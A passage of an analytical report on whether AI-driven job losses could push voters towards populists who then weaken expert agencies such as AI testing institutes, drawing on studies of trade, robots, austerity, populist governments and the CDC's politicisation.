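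Suppose that wages make up 60 percent of a country's income and profits 40 percent, and that the government collects 30 percent of wages and 15 percent of profits, which gives it 24 percent of national income. If AI shifted a tenth of national income from wages to profits, the government's share would fall to 22.5 percent, and the economy would have to grow by about 7 percent to make up the loss. If wages fell to 30 percent of national income, the economy would have to grow by 23 percent. Fast AI progress might produce either amount of growth within a few years, though the government would also be paying more in benefits.

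Tax revenue from AI might not arrive in time, or in the right country. A government loses income tax as soon as a worker loses their job, but a company that is investing heavily may report losses, and pay no tax on profits, for years. The largest profits would probably go to American developers and chip companies, so Britain could lose taxes on its office workers' wages and gain little in return. It could introduce a new tax on the use of AI, but ministers would have to design it and get it through Parliament during the same emergency.

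## Job losses, populist voting and distrust of experts

Premise 3 is that turmoil turns voters, and the governments they elect, against expert agencies. Populism is politics that sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite and claims to speak for the people alone. Technocracy is government by unelected people who hold power because of their expertise. An AI testing institute is technocratic in a small way, since scientists whom voters can't remove judge which models are dangerous. A populist could easily call these scientists part of the elite, especially if some had worked for AI companies.

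The premise combines three claims that people often treat as one:

- Economic dislocation makes people more likely to vote for populists.
- It lowers their trust in political institutions, such as parliament.
- It makes them hostile to expert agencies in particular.

Job losses, populist voting and distrust of experts could each occur without the others. A clerk whose insurance company replaced her with AI might vote for a populist party because it promises to protect jobs, yet still trust the agency that tests food. Her colleague might lose all faith in parliament and want scientists to have more power over AI.

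### Imports from China

Most of the evidence on how job losses affect voting comes from earlier economic shocks. The growth of Chinese exports from the 1990s is especially useful to study because it hit some places hard and barely affected others.

Suppose two towns voted alike in 2000. One makes furniture and the other makes aircraft parts. China then begins to export cheap furniture, and over ten years the populist vote rises by six percentage points in the furniture town and by two in the other. Both towns had the same government and the same national news, so these can't easily explain the extra four points. Researchers also adjust for other differences between the towns, such as age and education. Imports may still have grown because the local factories were already failing, so researchers check what China sold to other countries. If its furniture exports rose there too, the cause of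 the increase probably lay in China and not in the town.

This method measures only differences between places. If cheap imports also changed the mood of the whole country, that effect would be among the two points that both towns share and would not show up in the comparison. The same problem could arise with AI, because office workers live almost everywhere.

*Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to American politics from 2000 to 2016. China's share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 4.8 percent in 2000 to 15.1 percent in 2010. Areas that competed more directly with China turned more to Fox News, a right-leaning channel, and swung towards Republican presidential candidates. They also became more likely to elect a Republican to Congress in every election from 2010 to 2016.

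The effect on the Republicans' share of the congressional vote was small, and in some years negative. The Republicans won more seats because they gained votes in close districts, while the Democrats gained votes in safe ones. Donations rose from both left-wing and right-wing donors but not from moderates. Mostly white areas became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, and majority-minority areas became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Autor and colleagues call their evidence "strong though not definitive". It is also only partly about populism, since people can watch Fox News or vote for a conservative without being populists.

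In the first years after the United States made normal trade relations with China permanent, counties more exposed to Chinese competition moved towards the Democrats. That shift faded from 2010, as the Tea Party movement pulled the Republicans to the right. The same job losses can therefore help different parties, depending on what each party offers.

In Western Europe, China's share of manufacturing imports rose from about 1 percent in 1988 to 7 percent in 2007. *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism* (Colantone and Stanig, 2017) studied 76 elections in 15 countries over that period, using Chinese exports to the United States to isolate the effect of Chinese competition. Regions more exposed to that competition moved to the right and gave more votes to nationalist and radical-right parties. People in service and public-sector jobs, which Chinese imports did not threaten, shifted about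 as much as everyone else. Voters seem to have reacted to their region's economy as well as to their own circumstances. If AI displaced a minority of office workers, it could likewise change the votes of neighbours who had kept their jobs.

People who lose from trade don't turn to left-wing parties, even though these parties promise to compensate them. Colantone and Stanig suggest that voters stopped believing those promises, because governments struggle to tax companies that can move abroad, and came to prefer parties that promised to keep imports out. A party seeking the votes of people displaced by AI might similarly promise to restrict AI.

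### Robots and benefit cuts

Industrial robots are a closer parallel to AI because they replace workers directly. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) compared individuals in 13 Western European countries between 1999 and 2015. A person's current job is a poor measure of their exposure to robots, since a machine operator who lost work to a robot might now drive a taxi. The study therefore estimated exposure from the jobs each person would probably have held before robots spread, how easily a machine could do those jobs, and how quickly the country was buying robots. People with greater exposure were more likely to support the radical right.

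Losing benefits can have a similar effect. The spending cuts that shrank Britain's Health and Safety Executive after 2010 also reduced welfare spending per person by 23.4 percent in real terms within five years. The reduction ranged from 6.2 to 46.3 percent across districts, and the poorest areas lost most. In *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?*, Fetzer (2019) compared these districts and estimated that the cuts raised the vote for the UK Independence Party (UKIP), which campaigned to leave the EU, by between 3.5 and 11.9 percentage points.

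Fetzer also used a survey that questioned the same people year after year. Social housing tenants whose benefits were cut because they had a spare bedroom moved towards UKIP after the cut took effect. Comparing people with their own earlier views rules out fixed differences between them, such as upbringing, as the explanation, which makes the study stronger than one that compares only places.

Fetzer used the close link between UKIP votes and support for leaving the EU to calculate that the Leave vote in 2016 could have been at least six points lower without austerity. Leave won with 51.9 percent, so a fall of two points would have reversed the result. The calculation assumes that whatever moved people towards UKIP moved them towards Leave to a similar extent, which is plausible but hard to check.

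### Is the cause economic or cultural?

Yotam Margalit, a political scientist, argued in 2019 that economic shocks explain only a modest part of populist support, even if they sometimes decide elections. For example, if austerity added six points to the Leave vote in the Brexit referendum, it changed the outcome, but about 46 percent of voters would have chosen Leave without it.

Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart are the best-known advocates of a cultural explanation. They see populism largely as a reaction by older and more conservative people against liberal changes in society, including in attitudes to immigration, religion and the role of women. Poland fits this account better than the economic one, because it avoided a recession after the 2008 crash and still elected a populist government in 2015.

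But economic and cultural causes are hard to separate. Autor and colleagues describe theories in which a layoff makes people identify more strongly with their nation or ethnic group and less with their class. A survey would then record a cultural attitude that began with an economic loss. Colantone and Stanig (2019), in *The Surge of Economic Nationalism in Western Europe*, therefore treat the two explanations as partly rival and partly complementary. In the robot study, the link between exposure to robots and radical-right voting remained after the researchers controlled for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status and traditional values. If robots also made people more hostile to immigrants, controlling for that hostility would hide part of the robots' effect on voting.

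In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig said the team suspected that the decline of trade unions was one reason the reaction was right-wing. This is another reason not to expect the same result everywhere.

Margalit's objection matters less for AI oversight than for explaining populism in general. Even if economic shocks are not the main cause of populism, they can decide a close election, and even a narrow win can put an oversight body under a hostile minister.

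### Trust in political institutions

Yann Algan and colleagues studied European regions after the 2008 crash. Fetzer, reviewing their work, notes that the places and people that suffered more from the crisis became more populist and more distrustful of political institutions. To isolate the cause, Algan's team used the size of each region's construction industry before the crash, because regions that had depended on building lost the most jobs. Trust in other people barely changed, so the distrust of institutions was not just part of a general loss of trust.

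*We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), an early version of the robot research, found that people more exposed to robots were less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and felt less able to influence politics. Similarly, Fetzer found that people who lost benefits became more likely to report that they had no say in government policy and that public officials did not care.

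The belief that AI will replace jobs may lower trust in democracy even before anyone loses a job. Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026), in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, used a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Those who thought AI would replace jobs were less satisfied with democracy than those who thought it would create them. The researchers then ran experiments in Britain and the United States, each with about 1,200 people. Participants who read that AI would replace workers reported less trust in democracy, and less willingness to take part in political decisions about AI, than those who read that it would create jobs. Part of this difference may come from the job-creation message raising trust, and it is not known how long the difference would last. In LMU's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy*,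 Granulo suggests that better communication could change such beliefs, for example by telling people that democratic choices will shape AI's future.

The reported loss of interest in AI policy is harder to reconcile with the expectation that job losses will create pressure for oversight. People who feel powerless might intensely dislike AI but still not campaign for rules about it.

Dislocation therefore probably lowers trust in political institutions. But satisfaction with democracy is an imprecise measure of this trust, because it also falls when people dislike the party in power. It can recover after an election, while distrust of a particular agency might persist.

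### What AI has done to votes so far

Studies of AI itself don't yet show the pattern seen with imports and robots. Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, used job advertisements to compare US counties between the presidential elections of 2020 and 2024. An increase of about 0.1 percent in the share of vacancies for AI jobs raised the Democratic vote by 3.4 percentage points. Antoniades and colleagues argue that moderate voters rewarded the party in the White House for a stronger local economy, and that the new jobs attracted graduates, who lean Democratic. The swing is large for such a small difference in hiring, so AI vacancies may partly reflect other advantages of prosperous places, although the result survived several checks for this. The study is about places where AI created jobs, so it provides little evidence about the effects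 of layoffs.

*The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (Lall, 2026) found that people in Western Europe whose occupations were more exposed to AI were less likely to support the populist right or the left, and more likely to support the mainstream right. Lall attributes this to workers expecting AI to make them more productive and raise their pay. If so, their views could change quickly once AI began to replace them. *The Political Effects of the AI Revolution*, which uses about two decades of European survey data, also links AI exposure to lower support for right-wing populists, but only where AI complements a person's work. Much of that period came before ChatGPT, so the exposure scores may reflect the kinds of people who hold these jobs more than their experience of AI.

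Expecting to lose one's job to AI doesn't seem to make people populist. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind, the AI developer where Jacobs works. People who thought AI was likely to replace them were not significantly more likely to intend to vote for a right-wing or populist party. Many of them were not pessimistic about AI. Among those who expected AI to take their job, about half of the people who worked mainly for purpose, company or status thought it would increase the work available in their industry, compared with 23 percent of those who worked mainly for money.

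Expecting AI to harm a whole industry was more closely linked to political attitudes. In the British part of the survey, people who thought AI would damage jobs in their industry were more likely to believe that the political and economic system was "rigged". Jacobs stresses that this is only a correlation, and people who already think the system is rigged may expect AI to make things worse.

*Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, 2026) examines whether politicians could turn these worries into votes. It uses a November 2023 survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, grouped by their beliefs about AI. The largest group, 37.5 percent, thought that AI would replace workers and harm consumers while companies profited. Compared with people who expected AI to complement workers' skills, Americans in this group were more likely to have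 voted for Donald Trump in 2020, while Canadians were more likely to have voted for the left-wing New Democrats. The results show which parties' voters might be receptive to an anti-AI campaign, but they don't show that AI has changed anyone's vote, because people cast these votes before ChatGPT existed.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested campaign messages on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants saw either no message or an invented politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI. Of those who saw no message, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 percent were willing to sign a petition on the subject. The table gives the changes from those levels in percentage points.

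| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Gave job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No clear change |

The pessimistic statement persuaded people that politicians should act, but it did not make them more willing to act themselves. Two months later, a follow-up survey of 2,991 participants found no remaining effect on policy views. Battiston and colleagues think these results help explain why populist parties had not made AI a central issue, since most people held moderate views on it and speeches did not push them to extremes. But one short text from a fictional politician is a weak test compared with months of campaigning after real layoffs. The experiment also predates the hostility to data centres that shaped the 2026 midterms.

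### Would displaced professionals react like factory workers?

Imports and robots mainly hurt factory workers, whereas AI threatens many people with degrees. During earlier automation, populists directed anger about machines towards trade and migration. Borwein and colleagues point out that blaming immigrants for job losses may not appeal to educated office workers, who often have more liberal views on culture.

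Educated people also seem more attached to existing institutions. In Jacobs's British sample, graduates were less likely than other people of similar age and income to think the system was rigged or to want to dismantle political institutions, though the gaps were modest (0.2 and 0.28 standard deviations). People with high incomes were also less likely to think the system was rigged, by 0.31 standard deviations. Professionals may therefore trust institutions partly because they have done well under them. A lawyer who lost her career at 45 would keep her education but not her income, and no study has yet followed a large group of such people.

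Losing status may drive populist voting as much as losing money. Jacobs reviews earlier research in which generous welfare states failed to prevent workers exposed to automation from turning to populists, perhaps because benefits replace income but not status or purpose. That appears to conflict with Fetzer's finding that benefit cuts increased support for UKIP, but both could be true if losing a benefit angers people more than keeping it reassures them. If status matters this much, professionals might react more strongly to automation than factory workers did, because they have more status to lose.

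Displaced professionals might also distrust some experts but not others. A radiologist whose hospital replaced her with AI would probably still trust medical research, but she might have less respect for the officials who approved the software.

### Hostility to expert agencies

None of these studies reported whether job losses made people distrust regulators or scientists. Jacobs came closest by asking Britons whether they wanted to preserve or dismantle existing political institutions. People who thought AI would probably replace them were not significantly more likely to want those institutions dismantled. Fetzer's respondents who said officials did not care were complaining about being ignored, which is different from thinking officials are incompetent.

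Politicians have attacked experts during populist campaigns. In June 2016 Michael Gove, a minister who supported Brexit, dismissed economic organisations that had warned against leaving the EU, saying that people in Britain "have had enough of experts". But a politician's remark is poor evidence of what voters believed, or of whether losing work or benefits made them believe it.

Turmoil can even bring experts to power. In November 2011, during Italy's debt crisis, the economist Mario Monti became prime minister without standing for election and appointed a cabinet with no party politicians. His government was popular at first, but it raised taxes and the pension age. In the February 2013 election, Monti's alliance won about a tenth of the vote and the populist Five Star Movement about a quarter. Italians seem to have turned against these experts because of the losses they imposed, not because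 of the crisis that brought them in. An AI testing institute imposes few losses on ordinary people, but it might become unpopular if it blocked a useful product or if voters blamed it for layoffs it had no power to prevent.

Fear of AI may also increase demand for oversight. Regulating AI was one of the two most popular policies in Borwein and colleagues' survey, and people who expected AI to replace workers were more supportive of it than those who expected AI to help workers. A populist party that wanted the votes of people who fear replacement would have a reason to support AI regulation, though it could still attack the agency that carries it out.

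Populists don't always pursue the concerns that bring them votes. Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont describe a study by Borghetto and colleagues which found that populist parties across Europe gave welfare no more attention in parliament than other parties did, despite claiming to speak for ordinary people. Displaced workers who elected a populist government might therefore get little help, and a government that had disappointed them would have a motive to blame someone else.

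Of the three claims, only the link between dislocation and populist voting is well supported, and the evidence for it comes from studies of imports, robots and benefit cuts, not AI. The evidence linking dislocation to distrust of political institutions is weaker but fairly consistent. There is almost no evidence that job losses turn people against expert agencies in particular. Premise 3 could still hold without that link if people vote for populists because of their losses and those populists then weaken expert agencies for other reasons.

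## What populist governments do to expert agencies

A populist government can damage an expert agency even if its voters have nothing against experts. It may want to give the agency's jobs to its supporters, or the agency may have contradicted a minister in public.

### Autonomy in law and in practice

Agency autonomy is an agency's freedom to hire, judge and publish on expert grounds without political instruction. *The independence of regulatory authorities* distinguishes regulators' formal independence from their de facto independence, which the law influences but does not fully determine. For example, a minister might phone an agency's head every week with instructions even though a statute gives the head a fixed six-year term. An institute inside a ministry might have no legal protection and still work freely for years because ministers leave it alone.

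Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, tested how closely formal independence matched actual independence at regulators in Western Europe, using the appointment of chief executives as a sign of actual independence. Actual independence depended on formal independence, but also on the rule of law and the number of political actors able to block a change. A statute therefore protects an agency least where the governing party ignores the courts and no other political actor can block it.

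A corrupt or incompetent agency that answers to nobody can do great harm, so more autonomy isn't always better. In *What is Governance*, Fukuyama proposes judging a bureaucracy by its capacity and autonomy together. He uses this to explain why poor countries are advised to reduce their officials' autonomy while rich ones try to increase it.

### Six means of control

Populist governments can be right-wing, as in Hungary under Viktor Orbán, Poland under the Law and Justice party, Brazil under Jair Bolsonaro and the United States under Donald Trump, or left-wing, as in Mexico under Andrés Manuel López Obrador. Their methods overlap a good deal.

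Populist governments' most visible method of attacking an expert agency is to dismiss its head. In mid-2019 Brazil's space research institute, which tracks deforestation by satellite, reported a steep rise in forest clearing. Bolsonaro called the figures false, and in August the government dismissed the institute's director, Ricardo Galvão. The remaining scientists kept measuring, and their annual figures that November showed that clearing had risen by almost 30 percent. In August 2025 Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the figures that would show whether AI was destroying jobs. He did so hours after a weak jobs report, saying without evidence that someone had rigged the numbers.

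Populist governments also replace agencies' staff. Within weeks of taking office in 2015, Poland's Law and Justice party ended open competitions for about 1,600 senior civil service posts and let ministers fill them by appointment. The effect of such changes on an agency's work is usually hard to measure, but Poland's state stud farms, famous for Arabian horses, hold an annual auction whose revenue gives a rough measure. In early 2016 the government dismissed the directors of two of the farms and gave one of the posts to an economist with no background in breeding. The auction raised about €4 million in 2015 and about €400,000 in 2017. A single mare accounted for €1.4 million of the 2015 total, which exaggerates the fall, and the scandal over the dismissals may itself have kept buyers away.

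Hungary's Fiscal Council, set up in 2009 to check the government's budget forecasts, criticised Orbán's plans in 2010. By the end of that year parliament had removed almost all of the council's funding, and its analysts lost their jobs. The council continued with new members but no comparable staff. Unlike the cuts to British regulators after 2008, which were part of a general search for savings, this cut singled out a tiny body that had criticised the government's plans.

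A government that can't legally dismiss an official can abolish the official's office instead. Hungary's government closed the office of the data protection commissioner, András Jóri, at the end of 2011, although his term ran until September 2014, and opened a new authority under someone else. The EU's Court of Justice ruled this unlawful, but only in April 2014. Moving an office can also make its staff leave. In 2019 the first Trump administration moved two Department of Agriculture research agencies from Washington to Kansas City, and most of the employees told to relocate left their jobs instead. Heckman (2026), in *A judge just put USDA’s employee relocation plans on ice*, reports that a judge has blocked a larger move, of about 2,600 of the department's employees, while a legal challenge proceeds.

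A government can stop an agency from working by leaving its seats empty. Mexico's transparency institute needed five commissioners to rule on appeals against agencies that had refused to release information. In the spring of 2023 it had only four, because President López Obrador had vetoed two new commissioners and the Senate had not filled the seats. The institute could not make decisions for almost five months, until the Supreme Court let it rule with four. In late 2024, under López Obrador's successor and ally Claudia Sheinbaum, Congress changed the constitution to abolish the institute and six other autonomous bodies.

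Finally, a government can delay or suppress an agency's findings. Brazil's annual deforestation report for 2021, which showed the most clearing in 15 years, was dated 27 October, but the government released it on 18 November, after the UN climate conference in Glasgow had ended. A three-week delay matters little for a yearly total, but it could make a warning about an unreleased AI model useless if the model comes out in the meantime.

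### Populist mayors in Italy

Cases like these cannot show whether populists interfere more than other politicians do. Bellodi, Morelli and Vannoni tested this in *A Costly Commitment* by comparing Italian municipalities from 1998 to 2020 where a populist narrowly won the race for mayor with those where one narrowly lost. Because a few votes decided these races, the two groups should be alike on average, so later differences probably come from who won. Populists stood against other candidates in 7,897 elections and won 2,164 of them, though the estimates depend mainly on the close ones.

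| Yearly outcome | Average | Effect of a populist mayor |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover of senior managers | 0.23 | +0.13 |
| Senior managers with a degree | 44 percent | −13.1 percentage points |
| Public contracts that went over budget | 9 percent | +5.3 percentage points |
| Debts repaid relative to new debts | 1.03 | −0.05 |

Turnover here means departures plus arrivals, divided by the number of managers, so a town that replaced one of its four managers would score 0.5. The median municipality with any managers has four. In a town of that size, an extra 0.13 a year adds up to 2.6 more departures and arrivals over a mayor's five-year term, or slightly more than one extra manager replaced. A 13-point fall in the share of graduates is equivalent to half of such towns having one non-graduate manager in place of a graduate.

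Bellodi and colleagues explain this by the promises populists make. Voters who distrust politicians want simple commitments they can easily check, such as zero immigration, and a mayor who has made one doesn't want an official who explains why it won't work. Forced departures rose while voluntary ones hardly changed, which supports the idea that mayors pushed managers out. But the largest rise was in departures for "other reasons", a label that covers 2,341 of about 6,100 cases, so the evidence for why managers left is weaker than the evidence that more of them left.

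The populists were less likely to be incumbents, and any new mayor might bring in new managers, but the results held when the researchers compared only challengers. They could not fully separate populism from right-wing politics, because all but one of the parties they counted as populist were on the right. A degree is also a crude measure of expertise. Turnover did not rise among ordinary employees, whom a mayor can't easily replace.

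Non-populist politicians also cause such upheaval. Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2022) used the same method to study Brazilian towns where the mayor's party changed, whichever party won. New mayors replaced staff across many services, and test scores in the schools they controlled fell by 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations. Populism seems to worsen a problem that exists wherever politicians can hand out jobs.

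Research comparing countries is less exact, because countries differ in more than who won an election. In a 2020 article on democratic backsliding, Bauer and Becker found that many past populist governments purged officials. Funke, Schularick and Trebesch estimated that populist leaders eventually leave income per person about 10 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, but this estimate reflects everything those leaders did, including trade and budget policy.

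Bellodi and colleagues expect populists to do less damage where coalition partners or a council can restrain them. They cite a study of two populist mayors. The mayor of Padua had wide powers and used them to restrict immigrants, while the mayor of Wels, in Austria, had fewer and achieved little. National leaders usually have wide powers over a small institute, as the mayor of Padua did over his city, but what they would want from it depends on what they have promised. If an AI testing institute found a new model unsafe, it would get in the way of a leader who had promised an AI boom, and if it found the model harmless, it would get in the way of one who had promised to ban AI.

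### The United States since 2025

#### Staff cuts and job protection

In 2025 the Trump administration paid employees to resign, laid others off and restricted hiring. According to GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), nearly 378,000 people left 22 large departments and agencies that year, and about 127,000 joined. The total workforce fell by more than 11 percent. The Department of Education lost more than 45 percent of its staff, while Homeland Security lost about 1 percent.

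These totals do not measure how much expertise the government lost. The American Institute of Physics cites an estimate that federal science agencies lost nearly 118,000 employees between September 2024 and February 2026. That is almost half of the net loss GAO reported for a slightly shorter period, so it must include many people who are not scientists.

Most career civil servants can appeal if the government dismisses them. In June 2026 Trump took this right away from about 8,000 of them by moving their posts into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career. *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar, 2026) examines the 229-page list of posts. The list includes 137 positions at the White House budget office, which has 518 employees, but only 81 at the Department of Agriculture, which has more than 74,000. Most of the listed posts are held by senior managers, but some are held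 by epidemiologists and health scientists. The Miami Herald reported that the list also includes senior staff who oversee AI inside agencies.

The administration had originally expected to move 50,000 people into the new category. Bednar, a law professor who opposes the policy, thinks it started with fewer to improve its chances in court and will add more. The new category also weakens protection for whistleblowers. According to OPM (2026), the government's personnel office, the employees' own agencies will enforce the rules against retaliation, which a separate watchdog, the Office of Special Counsel, used to do.

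Fear of dismissal can affect people who keep their jobs. *Slaughter's Silence* (Bednar, 2026) compares surveys of federal employees. In 2024, 72 percent thought they could report a violation of the law without reprisal, but in a later survey only 22.5 percent did. Job satisfaction fell from 64 to 32.7 percent. The surveys were similar but not identical, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to answer the second, but these differences probably don't explain all of a gap of almost 50 points. Employees who expect to be punished for reporting problems make poor safety testers, because safety tests are mainly for finding problems.

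#### The Supreme Court and independent agencies

By law, a president could dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which deals with competition and consumer protection, only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump dismissed one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, saying that keeping her was inconsistent with the administration's priorities, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in Trump v. Slaughter that this restriction was unconstitutional. It overruled a 1935 decision against President Franklin Roosevelt, who had tried to remove an FTC commissioner.

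The ruling applies directly only to the FTC. But the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that dozens of other commissions have similar protections against removal, which now look precarious. The Court reasoned that writing binding rules, deciding cases and suing companies are uses of executive power, which belongs to the president. It made an exception for the Federal Reserve because of its distinct history.

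This creates a difficulty for anyone who wants an independent American regulator of frontier AI. A commission that could stop a company from releasing a model would almost certainly exercise executive power, so the president could dismiss its members at will. Congress might be able to protect the leaders of a body that only tested models and published the results, because the Court did not define the limits of executive power, but that body would need somebody else to act on its findings. (The ruling changes little for CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department and never had such protection.)

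According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress could also require Senate approval for more appointments, or forbid a commission to act unless enough members are present. But a quorum rule can backfire, as it did in Mexico. Bednar points out that a president could now disable a commission by dismissing enough of its members.

The Court also left open whether presidents can dismiss lower officials and ordinary civil servants in the same way. Federal judges have so far been reluctant to allow this. Furman (2026), in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*, held that the government broke the law when it dismissed the prosecutor Maurene Comey by email. Chuzi (2026), who has a stake in the matter because he represents dismissed employees, reads that judgment and a similar one about a senior finance official as a challenge to the administration's view of its powers, in *Article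 II firings don't erase federal employees' civil service protections*. Wagner (2026), in *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*, reported that in December another judge let a dismissed immigration judge's case go ahead.

However, most employees must first complain to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a federal appeals board. Earlier in 2026 the board ruled that the administration could dismiss agencies' in-house judges without cause, according to Bloomberg Government's *Agency Judges’ Job Protections Take Hit in Boost for Trump Power* (2026). A win may also come too late to restore an agency's expertise. Comey lost her job in July 2025 and won her case in October 2026, but had apparently accepted another job by that December, so she received back pay and did not return. AI developers are eager to hire testers, so a dismissed tester would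 probably take another job much sooner.

### The democratic case for political control

One argument for political control of expert agencies is that voters elect presidents and ministers but not the staff of a testing institute. In Trump v. Slaughter, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that officials must be removable to "remain accountable to the President, and the President to the people", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. Another argument is more practical. The White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* reports that two-thirds of senior federal executives say their agencies rarely or never reassign or dismiss managers who perform badly.

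Political supervision can also improve an agency's work. *The Sad Myth of Independent Agencies*, from AEI, a conservative think tank, argues that independent agencies have often been slow to weigh costs against benefits rigorously, and that White House review may improve their decisions.

This reply justifies political control over an agency's priorities better than control over its findings. Voters can reasonably expect a new government to decide whether an AI institute works on bioweapons or on fraud, and whether to act on what it finds. But they gain nothing if the government also decides the test results, because then neither they nor the minister can know whether a model is dangerous. Galvão was dismissed in a dispute over a measurement, and Slaughter was dismissed at least nominally over priorities. A government that can dismiss people at will can do so for either reason, and a director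 who can lose her job over priorities will also be cautious about reporting unwelcome findings. Bednar adds that presidents' success in carrying out their plans depends more on capable agencies than on tight control of them, which would make dismissing experts a mistake even by the president's own goals.

### Strict rules without experts

Populists are sometimes tough on business. The first Trump administration sued Google in 2020 for monopolising internet search. López Obrador's government required black warning labels on unhealthy food. In September 2025, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator whom many call a populist, and a Democratic colleague proposed a bill that would make developers of the most advanced AI submit to federal testing before release. A populist who won power by attacking AI companies might give an oversight body more money and legal power than a moderate would.

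A government can regulate AI strictly without giving oversight to independent experts. Italy passed a national AI law in September 2025 under Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni, who leads a party that Bellodi and colleagues count as populist. The law made harmful deepfakes a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, but it gave the main supervisory role to the national cybersecurity agency, which answers to the prime minister. Two years earlier, the country's independent data protection authority had blocked ChatGPT for about a month, and Matteo Salvini, the leader of another populist party, called the decision disproportionate.

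Some strict rules need few experts to enforce. An inspector with no technical training can see whether a company is building a data centre where the law forbids one. But deciding whether an unreleased model could help someone make a virus takes skilled people, secure computers and weeks of work. Suppose developers submit 20 models a year and two of them are dangerous. A good team might catch both and wrongly block one of the safe models. If the team couldn't tell them apart, the government would have to either block all 20 and face justified complaints about the 18 safe ones, or trust the developers' own tests.

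Strict rules are also easier to overturn if a government can't show the evidence for them. In 2023 López Obrador banned genetically modified maize in tortillas and dough. The United States challenged the ban under their trade agreement, and in December 2024 a panel ruled that Mexico had not based it on a proper risk assessment. Mexico withdrew the restrictions within weeks. Trade law played a large part in that outcome, and scientific evidence mattered less when Mexico later amended its constitution to ban planting such maize. But an AI company fighting a ban in court would similarly argue that the government hadn't properly assessed the risks, and the government would need credible experts to respond.

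A populist government that understood its need for experts on frontier AI could hire them. But many of these experts have worked for AI companies, so a government elected to fight those companies might not trust them. The experts also might not want to work for a government that dismisses people for unwelcome results.

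## How COVID-19 made public health agencies a partisan issue

The American experience of COVID-19 shows that a crisis can turn people against expert agencies, although studies of job losses don't show that hardship does. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, lost many Republicans' trust during the pandemic and many Democrats' trust after the change of government in 2025. This is an example of politicisation, the process by which an agency's staffing, findings or public standing comes to depend on party allegiance.

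### From shared trust to a partisan split

As the pandemic began, 85 percent of Americans and 90 percent of Republicans trusted the CDC to give them reliable information, according to KFF's *Challenges for Rebuilding Trust in the CDC* (2025), which draws on the health research group's own polls. In late March 2020, KFF found that about four in ten Americans had already lost a job or income, yet majorities in both parties still trusted most official sources. The main exception was President Trump, whom 89 percent of Republicans and 12 percent of Democrats trusted for information about the virus.

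The burden of restrictions soon spread to almost everyone. *Following the Science?*, a study of governors' decisions, notes that 42 of 50 governors ordered people to stay at home within 19 days. The CDC did not issue these orders, because states hold most public health powers, but governors cited its guidance. The virus had hit large, mostly Democratic cities first, so many Republican areas closed businesses and schools before they had seen many deaths. *KFF Health Tracking Poll* (Kirzinger, Hamel and colleagues, 2020) found that by late April, 64 percent of Democrats but only 27 percent of Republicans thought the worst was yet to come.

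The CDC's advice also kept changing. In February 2020 it did not recommend masks for healthy people, but in April it did. In May 2021 it told vaccinated people that they could stop wearing masks indoors, and on 27 July it told them to start again wherever the virus was spreading widely. A more contagious variant had arrived by then, which was a good reason to change the advice, but the CDC did not publish its main evidence, a study of an outbreak in Provincetown, Massachusetts, until three days later. It also made mistakes, such as sending out faulty test kits in early 2020. Its director, Rochelle Walensky, admitted in 2022 that its performance had fallen short. The share of adults with high confidence in the CDC dropped from 82 percent in February 2020 to 68 percent that May and 56 percent in 2022, according to *Change in confidence in public health entities among US adults between 2020–2024*.

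Trump criticised the CDC's guidance on reopening schools and called its director, Robert Redfield, whom his own administration had appointed, "confused" about vaccines. *An Experimental Study on how Messaging from CDC Affects Attitudes* says that attacks on the agency became a staple of Republican politics. In June 2023, House Republicans accused Walensky of misrepresenting how well the vaccines worked. Medical Xpress (2020) reported that by October 2020 members of both parties distrusted government scientists, Democrats because they worried that politicians were pressuring the scientists, and Republicans because they thought the scientists wanted to make Trump look bad.

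By September 2023, only 40 percent of Republicans trusted the CDC's information about vaccines, compared with 88 percent of Democrats. Part of the drop among Republicans since 2020 may reflect doubts about the COVID-19 vaccines, which did not exist when pollsters first asked about the virus. Hardship and changing advice can't explain the gap between the parties on their own, because they affected supporters of both. Party leaders probably account for much of the gap, though they may also have been following voters who already disliked government restrictions. *Rapidly diverging public trust in science in the United States*, which covers 1972 to 2022, found that conservatives had recently come to trust science less and liberals had come to trust it more. The rise among liberals also matters, because an agency that one party defends passionately can start to seem as if it belongs to that party.

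### Threats, departures and new laws

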